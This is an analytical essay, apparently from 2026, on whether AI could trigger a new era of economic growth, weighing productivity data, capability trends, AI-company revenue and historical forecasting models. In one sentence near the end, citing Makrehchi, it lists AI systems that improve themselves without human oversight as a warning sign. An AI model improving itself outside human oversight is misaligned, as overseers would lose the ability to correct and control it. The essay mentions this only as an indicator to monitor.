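| United States, OECD | – | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

At 3.3% a year, world output doubles in about 21 years. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Adding 0.6 points to world growth would shorten the doubling time to about 18 years, which is far from a new growth era. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it.

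Two large shocks are currently pushing total world growth in opposite directions. War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, while spending on AI chips and data centres has supported growth. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reports the IMF's view that the world economy is neither simply slowing nor accelerating, and that growth is moving towards countries that benefit from AI demand. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) gives the most striking example, a forecast of 10.7% growth for Taiwan.

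Taiwan's boom shows that AI can already change the growth of a whole economy, but the boom comes from selling hardware to AI companies and would end if they stopped building. For faster growth to last, AI has to make its users more productive. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that, according to the IMF, whether it will do so "remains to be seen".

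American productivity is the best place to look for a new transition, because American firms have invested heavily in AI and the data are good. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But growth between 2007 and 2019 was unusually weak. The average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so productivity growth has returned to normal. It has also slowed as AI spending has risen. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

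The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which productivity growth switches between long periods of high and low average growth, and calculates the probability that the economy is now in a high one. With data to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% using output per hour and 21% using total factor productivity (TFP). The first probability is higher because firms have given workers more equipment and software, which raises output per hour without making the economy more efficient overall.

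The San Francisco Fed's economists also ran the model on data that stopped in 1997, when the computer boom was under way. The signals were mixed then too, with output per hour again pointing more strongly to high growth than TFP did. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism. The comparison is fair, but what the model counts as high growth is a period like the late 1990s boom, which raised productivity growth for only about a decade. Even a probability of 100% would be evidence of another such decade, a much smaller change than a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

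### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what national accounts should show if an economy is approaching explosive growth. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his model, computers and software (information capital) keep getting better and cheaper, and the outcome depends on how easily they can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Since the economy can produce more of this capital, growth then accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, the other inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop adding to it.

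Explosive growth can start slowly. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Growth took about 70 years to become extreme. Wage growth also accelerated, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

He first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly becoming cheaper, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, goods whose prices fell fastest instead took a slightly smaller share of spending, which reduced growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception because its share rose, but he found no consistent pattern within it. He then tested six signs on the production side.

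| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but reaching 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
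| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century from dominating |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, caused by unmeasured improvements in computing | Negative |

He chose 80% for capital's share because growth passes 20% a year at about that point in his simulation. He concluded that a singularity was not near and was probably at least a century away. His data end between 2012 and 2015, so they predate the current AI boom.

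The productivity test is still negative. Nordhaus reported TFP growth of 1.0% a year for 2000–2014, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the same rate for 2019–2025. Growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) series, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, fell by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That drop may shrink, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its estimate of second-quarter growth in output per hour from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%.

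Capital's share of income has continued to rise. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, so by his measure capital's share would now be 47%. At his projected rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, that share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, almost exactly when he expected. At twice that rate, it would reach 80% in about 35 years.

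A rising capital share fits Jones and Tonetti's future of full automation, but the rise also has causes other than AI. Workers' share has been falling for decades, since long before AI could do much office work, and GDN Online attributes this partly to weaker unions and globalisation.

The ratio of capital to output has changed slightly. In 2025 capital grew by 2.7% and output by 2.6%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, capital grew by about 3.0% and output by 2.4%, according to the San Francisco Fed's figures. Nordhaus's sign requires an accelerating gap, which one year of heavy building cannot establish.

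Information capital is more clearly gaining importance. Software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of American capital growth in 2024, up from 1.4 of 3.0 in 2019. Computers and related equipment added only 0.3 points in 2024, but the detailed data end that year. Bentzien reports that American digital investment is now well above its dot-com peak as a share of GDP.

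Overall, the new data do not change Nordhaus's conclusion. They are weaker evidence against a future transition than against one beginning now, because he estimated how well computers replace workers (the elasticity of substitution) from periods when computers could do relatively few tasks. If AI can do many more, the elasticity could rise, and projections based on the old trends would then date the transition too late.

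### Has AI progress itself accelerated?

Measures of AI ability show a much clearer acceleration than economic data do. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The score rose about 15 points a year after that date, which implies about 8 before. An Epoch update from September 2026 puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 150 (OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), or about 16 points a year.

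These figures suggest that the pace of progress increased once and then held steady for more than two years. If AI progress were speeding up further AI progress, the pace should have kept rising. But the figures are limited evidence against such feedback, because the index has no natural unit. A steady 15 points a year could correspond to steady, growing or shrinking gains in useful work.

METR, which tests AI systems on long tasks, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the same series, depending on where the fit begins. The last column shows what a 16-hour horizon would become after one year on each trend.

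| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold | 58 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 110 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 275 hours |

The results range from about one and a half to seven weeks of full-time work. A real acceleration would make doubling times shorter for later starting dates, as they are here. But a few unusually good models also affect the estimate more when the period is short, and a claim of acceleration needs stronger evidence when the starting date was chosen after seeing the data, as with English growth.

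Later estimates support a faster pace than the average since 2019 but suggest that a doubling time of 89 days was too short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated in May 2026 that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size to the end of a two-year series would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only about four days.

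METR's newest estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works when the model succeeds at many short tasks and fails at many long ones. The current collection has too few very long tasks, so for the best models the crossing point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a handful of results can move it a long way. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable. It lists the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, as "at least 16 hours", and says its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust either. Progress could have sped up or slowed down since then without showing in this measure.

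### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct sign of a feedback loop would be faster research at AI companies, but most of the evidence for this is self-reported. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do.

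These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Anthropic also looked at speed in September and found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two results are compatible, because if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had continued as before, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time, including the time people spend choosing problems, checking results and waiting for experiments to run.

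Anthropic's result is more informative than most company claims because it is less flattering to the company's product. It is still consistent with a substantial speed-up of less than a factor of two, and it could soon be out of date if Claude's share keeps growing as it did between February and August. It provides no evidence that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

### How soon a small sector could matter

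AI companies' revenue is growing at a pace that could change the world economy if it lasted. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, although an August report had put it just above $40 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. The Axios and Reuters figures add up to about $135 billion, or 0.11% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion at market prices.

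Suppose that world output grows by 5% a year in money terms, including inflation. If the two companies' combined revenue multiplies by a factor f each year, the time until it equals 10% of world output is

years = ln(10 / 0.11) / ln(f / 1.05)

| Revenue multiplies each year by | Years to reach 10% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.6 | 2039 |
| 3 | 4.3 | early 2031 |
| 10 | 2.0 | autumn 2028 |

The dates depend far more on the growth factor than on the uncertain starting figure. If combined revenue is really $105 billion, each date moves back by less than a year. Tripling is close to OpenAI's recent growth, since its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. If all the revenue represented extra output, tripling would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Normal growth in 2026 is therefore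 consistent even with the second row of the table.

However, revenue is a poor measure of what a company adds to output. A company's value added is its revenue minus what it buys from other businesses. If an AI company earns $100 and pays $60 for rented computers and electricity, it adds $40. Some revenue also replaces other spending, as when a firm cancels a contract with human programmers to pay for AI. But revenue leaves out the benefit to free users and the benefit to paying customers beyond what they pay. The total here also omits AI that companies such as Google build into their existing products. An annualised figure extrapolates from a recent month or quarter, so it exceeds actual yearly sales when a company is growing fast.

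Growth this fast usually slows as a sector runs out of new customers, competitors cut prices, and suppliers cannot build power stations and chip factories quickly enough. Finance could also limit AI's growth. Mint reports an IMF scenario in which AI disappoints, American shares fall by 20%, and global growth is 1.1% below the main forecast by 2028. To reach 10% of world output, AI companies would have to earn about a seventh as much as all the world's workers, if Hanson is right that labour receives about 70% of income. They could hardly do that without taking over much of the work people are now paid to do.

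### What to look for by 2030

Four more annual growth figures will be available by the end of 2030. Given how much American TFP growth normally varies, that is enough to detect a lasting rise of about 1.2 percentage points, if researchers fix the starting date in advance. A smaller rise could go undetected. A rise that began a new growth era should be much larger, although it might start after 2030.

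The thresholds below are rough, but they lie far enough from today's values that normal fluctuations would rarely cross them.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Evidence for a new era by 2030 | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | 3.1–3.2% a year | above 7.3%, the highest since 1950, and not a rebound from recession | still between 2.5% and 4% |
| US output per hour | 2.1% a year | above 4% for three years in a row | near 2%, although most workers use AI daily |
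| Workers' share of US output | 53% | falling by more than 2 points a year | falling by half a point a year or less |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 0.1% of world output | above 5%, and still at least doubling each year | below 1%, and growing by less than half each year |
| Pace of AI research | no sustained doubling at Anthropic | several doublings, confirmed by outsiders | little change after AI does most of the work |

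The rows are more informative together than separately. High revenue with ordinary productivity growth would suggest that AI companies were mostly taking business from others. American productivity growth of 3% for several years would fit a repeat of the 1990s, and forecasters would have to wait to see whether it faded. Wide use without faster growth would be the strongest evidence against a transition led by present kinds of AI, because slow adoption could no longer explain the delay. If few people were using AI intensively by 2030, ordinary growth would leave the question almost as open as it is now.

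## Turning the historical pattern into a forecast

Forecasters who take the outside view estimate the chance of an event from how often similar events happened before, leaving aside the details of the case. For example, an insurer who knows how many houses in a town burn down each year can set a premium without inspecting anyone's wiring. This works well when there are many similar events. World growth has had only two clear transitions, so the forecast depends largely on what the forecaster chooses to count.

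Forecasters can disagree even about which past events belong in the reference class. Those who see AI as a possible new growth era would count farming and industry, while those who see it as a general-purpose technology would count steam, electricity and computing, most of which started no new era. The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* mentions a third possible comparison, the evolution of a more intelligent species. It adds that with so few cases, a forecaster's opinion about what is different this time can easily outweigh the base rate.

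### The choice of clock

Suppose the forecaster settles on farming and industry. The next choice is a clock, meaning the quantity against which to measure how often transitions happen. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate on that clock, the chance of at least one more is

chance = 1 − e^(−k × new / past)

where k is the number of past transitions, "past" is the amount of the clock that has already run, and "new" is the amount that will run during the forecast period. The table uses k = 2, a period of 25 years and world growth of 3.3% a year.

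| Clock | Past amount | Next 25 years | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 2 million BCE | 2 million | 25 | 0.0025% |
| Years since 10,000 BCE | 12,000 | 25 | 0.4% |
| Doublings of output since 2 million BCE | about 25 | 1.2 | 9% |
| Doublings of output since 10,000 BCE | about 16 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Years lived by all people | about 3 trillion | 220 billion | 14% |

In the third row, two transitions in 25 doublings give a chance of 8% per doubling, and a doubling takes 20 to 25 years at recent growth rates. The last row makes sense if transitions come from people's ideas, because a century with a billion people then offers more chances for a transition than a century with a million. It uses Hanson's population figures for the hunting era and the usual population totals after that.

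The highest chance in the table is more than 5,000 times the lowest, but the clocks are not equally credible. If a transition were equally likely in any of the past two million years, the chance of both falling in the last 12,000 would be about 1 in 28,000. Measured in doublings, the transitions are spaced quite evenly: the first came after about nine and the second after about eight more. The doublings clock is also less sensitive to bad data, since a tenfold error in the founding population changes the total by only 3.3 doublings.

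Other assumptions matter more. If world growth slows to 2% a year, the 9% figure falls to 5.5%, because fewer doublings fit into 25 years. Counting only the Industrial Revolution gives 5%, and counting the rise in English growth in the seventeenth century as a third transition gives 13%. The fourth row is too high because it starts at the farming transition and also counts it. Only the industrial transition should count from that date, which halves the figure to 7%.

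Even if the doublings clock is right, two past transitions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be between about an eighth of the observed rate and three and a half times it, which puts the probability of another transition in the next 25 years between 1% and 29%.

### What forecasters take from the pattern

Christiano's reasoning in his exchange with Garfinkel is close to the doublings clock. He thinks accelerations happen more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output carries a significant chance of one. He would lower that chance somewhat today, and raise the chance of stagnation, because growth has been slowing for decades. He summarizes the historical evidence on whether growth will take off soon as "maybe, maybe not".

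He still considers this conclusion important because many people start from a strong assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also weakens the argument that our century cannot be special because most centuries aren't. Beyond that, he says he looks at what is happening in technology. The 9% figure supports this approach because it is too high to ignore but low enough that evidence about AI should count for more.

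Davidson examined how far to trust Roodman's model, which gives a 50% chance that GWP will be growing by 30% a year or more by 2043. He thinks the date is too early, because the model's median for growth in 2020 was 7%, when the leading economies were growing at about 2%. From the formula for the years left before a singularity, the time a hyperbola takes to get from growth rate g to 30% is

years = (1/g − 1/0.30) / B

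With B = 0.55, this comes close to the dates Davidson found when he forced the model to start from slower growth.

| Growth in 2020 | Growth reaches 30%, by the formula | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Davidson cautions that these adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. One reader suggested that growth might only look slow because price indices handle new products such as the iPhone badly. Davidson answered that growth figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem, so correcting for it need not bring the recent figures closer to the curve.

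Davidson's deeper objection is that Roodman's curve describes growth while the feedback loop between people and ideas is running, and the demographic transition broke that loop. The curve therefore cannot be used to predict when AI might restart it. Davidson concludes that the model is useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but for little else. This seems right, and it applies equally to Hanson's dates.

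Garfinkel is even more sceptical. He would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed parameters described the past ten thousand years, because they look so varied to him, and he suspects that we may be very ignorant. Roodman replied that even crude outside views tend to improve forecasts when combined with detailed knowledge. That is true in general, but combining views helps most when their errors are independent. Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve share much of their data, so their agreement that growth could explode adds little evidence.

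Karnofsky has the most at stake in the answer, because he argues that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he asks what would remain of his case if the past turned out to be a series of separate eras. He uses history partly to support economic models in which full automation leads to explosive growth, and he accepts that separate eras would weaken this support. He also uses it to answer people who demand exceptional proof because AI would break a pattern of constant growth. That answer holds under either version of history, because growth has not been constant in the long run.

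He is convincing on the second purpose, but less so when he says that a replacement forecast based on eras would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He relies on the faster of Hanson's two models, although the slower one fits the past almost as well.

### A mixture of two models

A forecaster who cannot choose between models can give each a weight and update the weights as new data arrive. Suppose someone in 2019 gave equal weight to two models of GWP. In the steady model, GWP grows by 3% a year, with random variation of about 2 percentage points. The other model is Roodman's curve, which has much larger random swings.

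By 2025 GWP had grown by about 19%. The steady model's central forecast was 19%, with a typical error of 5%, and the curve's was 55%, with a typical error of 25%. If the errors follow a normal distribution in logarithms, the steady model gave the actual result about nine times the probability that the curve did. A factor of 1.8 comes from the curve's worse central forecast, and a factor of 5 comes from its typical error being five times as large, which spread its probability over a wider range of outcomes. The weight on the curve therefore falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

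The table shows what this mixture implies for later years, with GWP in 2025 set to 1 and random variation left out. The curve reaches infinity around 2050 if it is restarted from actual output in 2025.

| Year | Steady model | Roodman's curve | Average, 10% weight on the curve | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2045 | 1.8 | 16 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 2049 | 2.0 | 185 | 20 | 2.0 |

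The forecaster thinks steady growth is nine times as likely as the curve, but the average for 2049 is still ten times the median and matches neither model's prediction. Cutting the curve's weight to 1% would still leave an average of 3.9. The median barely changes until the curve's weight approaches 50%, and then it jumps.

Roodman accepts the extreme version of this result. His model assigns some probability to infinite output, so expected future output is infinite for anyone who gives the model any weight. He sees this as a reason to assign extreme outcomes a higher probability, even if the conventional forecast is stagnation. Forecasters should consider such outcomes, but an infinite average is useless for comparing forecasts. The probability that growth passes 30% by a given date is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how large the economy becomes afterwards.

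The update from 50% to 10% also applies only to the hypothesis that growth was already accelerating. If growth will stay near 3% until AI restarts the feedback loop between output and ideas, we should have seen the same growth from 2019 to 2025. Growth figures cannot yet make that second hypothesis less likely, so a forecaster has to judge it from evidence about AI.

### Adding evidence about AI

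Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of evidence. The forecaster turns the historical chance into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence about AI would be if a transition were coming than if it were not. The table shows the resulting chance of a transition in the next 25 years.

| Historical chance | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
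|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (years since 10,000 BCE) | 0.8% | 2% | 7% |
| 9% (doublings since 2 million BCE) | 17% | 33% | 66% |
| 14% (years lived by all people) | 25% | 45% | 77% |

Estimating the ratio is the hard part. Rapid investment should get a low one, because railways and the internet also attracted enormous sums and neither started a new growth era. Machines that do a wide range of skilled mental work should get a higher one, because no earlier boom produced them, but that also means nobody can calculate the ratio from past cases. Ordinary productivity growth despite wide use of AI would have a ratio below 1. Better test scores, higher revenue and more investment should not each get a separate ratio, because they all partly reflect the same improvement in the technology.

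### The case for slow change

History also provides an argument against a fast transition. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, starts with the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a century to appear, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Early engines produced only back-and-forth motion, used too much coal to be economical in most places, and were far too heavy for a vehicle. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because trains did not carry goods to the door.

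Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI. Developers have to build a capable model and turn it into a product, users have to learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models mostly affect the first. Narayanan says in slides for a talk on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, that this would hold even if AI kept improving rapidly.

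They also dispute the evidence for fast adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Millions of people can also have access to a new ability without changing how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Other measures point to faster adoption. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, though this includes occasional users. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares several technologies from the same starting point and finds that electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to first usable product, while computing and AI each took six. It concludes that AI's spread at work has been fast but has precedents.

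Supporters of a faster transition reply that AI could remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their case that advanced systems might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up their own use. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what work they would move to if machines took over that too.

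The slow-change argument is persuasive for the next few years, when people will still have to redesign most of the work themselves. It weakens as AI learns to do the redesigning. It also assumes that existing organisations must adopt the technology, but a new way of producing can spread because its users outgrow everyone else, as farmers outgrew foragers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, although they expect obstacles outside the technology to limit the effect of self-improvement.

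A transition that takes decades may also end sooner than it sounds, because it may have already begun. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* dates the AI breakthrough to 2012, when a program called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition. A thirty-year transition that began then would finish in 2042. Crawford thinks AI could bring a new age with sustained double-digit growth, so he disagrees with Hanson mainly about speed.

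### Whether the dispute is really about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreement over whether AI will transform society is more about the past and future of technological change than about the technology itself. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and sceptics, who answer three questions differently: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They think transformationalists have more to prove, because their case requires a favourable answer to all three.

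The disputes over clocks and reference classes support much of this. Two people with the same growth figures can reach estimates of 0.4% or 14% because they disagree about which part of the past is relevant. But Fisher and Severini overstate how much a forecast of a growth transition must assume. A transition requires machines that can do the work, whether or not philosophers would call them intelligent. It doesn't require technology to keep improving exponentially, since both earlier transitions broke the existing trend. A forecast of steady 3% growth also assumes that a historical pattern will continue.

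Sceptics' curves can also give wrong forecasts. Fisher and Severini note that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Researchers can now test part of the disagreement by measuring how long a task AI can complete and whether firms that use it produce more.

### Expert forecasts

Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and do not directly predict growth. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree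 AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, put the median date at 2050. This implies about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050 (half of 80%). As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a general AI system much sooner.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings clock | a new growth era begins | 9% by about 2050 |
| Davidson, starting from 3.5% growth | GWP grows by 30% a year | even chance by about 2075 |
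| Forecasting Research Institute | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 40% by 2050 |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | median of October 2032 |

If AGI always started a new growth era at once, moving from the historical 9% to the experts' 40% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. If AGI started one by 2050 in only a quarter of cases, the experts' forecast would imply a 10% chance of a new era, close to the historical figure. The two kinds of forecast therefore conflict only if AGI would change growth quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that it would.

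Expert surveys are not fully independent of the historical argument. Fisher and Severini note that people who answer questions about AGI are more likely to take the idea seriously, and that many grew up with theories of accelerating change. Both factors could bias surveys toward faster progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

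### Speed and warning signs

History is an even weaker guide to how fast the economy will grow in the next era than to when that era will begin. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford (2025) puts annual growth at less than a hundredth of a per cent in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and single digits in the industrial age, and extends the pattern to double digits in the next. If the growth rate rose tenfold from 3.3%, the economy would double every two and a half years. If it rose 150-fold, as is typical between Hanson's eras, the economy would double about every seven weeks. Both outcomes fit the broad pattern, and two past transitions are too few to rule out either.

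A faster era would also come with less warning. If a small new sector drives the transition, as in Hanson's account, it must double about three and a half times to grow from 1% to 10% of the economy. That takes half a century if the sector doubles every 15 years, eight years if it doubles every two and a half, and about six months if it doubles every seven weeks. In the last case, annual growth figures would arrive too late to be useful.

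Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes warning signs that do not depend on growth figures. Three of them are AI performance that simple trends no longer predict, systems that improve themselves without human oversight, and harms that grow faster than regulators can respond. The others are an end to shortages of computing power, energy and data, and changes that overwhelm schools, courts and labour markets within months. Self-improvement and the end of shortages are the most relevant to growth, because they directly affect whether output and ideas could increase each other without people. Predictable progress offers little reassurance, since steady improvement can still reach the point at which machines can replace workers.

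Makrehchi also argues that no past change was a true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed even the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. That may offer reassurance that institutions will survive, but it isn't evidence against faster growth, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth permanently even though societies absorbed it.

### Harm during a transition

A transition can raise output and still make many people worse off for a long time. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* claims that farming worsened health and shortened lives for around ten thousand years, and that industrialization did the same for about a century, with child deaths rising in crowded towns. The essay suggests that if AI follows the same trend, the bad period might be very short and very severe.

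The evidence for a general rule is thin. The essay's further examples, including writing and iron, come from ChatGPT's answer to an admittedly leading question. Vaccines and sanitation are counterexamples, because they helped people almost immediately. Readers also pointed out that cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was normal long before factories, so industry did not cause all the suffering that accompanied it. The extrapolation from ten thousand years to a hundred and then to one rests on two cases, so it has the same weakness as Hanson's forecast.

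The history of British weaving supports a narrower warning, that a technology's early effect on workers can be the opposite of its later effect. As the IMF (2025) recounts, mechanisation at first increased the need for weavers and raised their wages. Then the power loom took over weaving itself, and hand-loom weavers with few other jobs open to them worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay.
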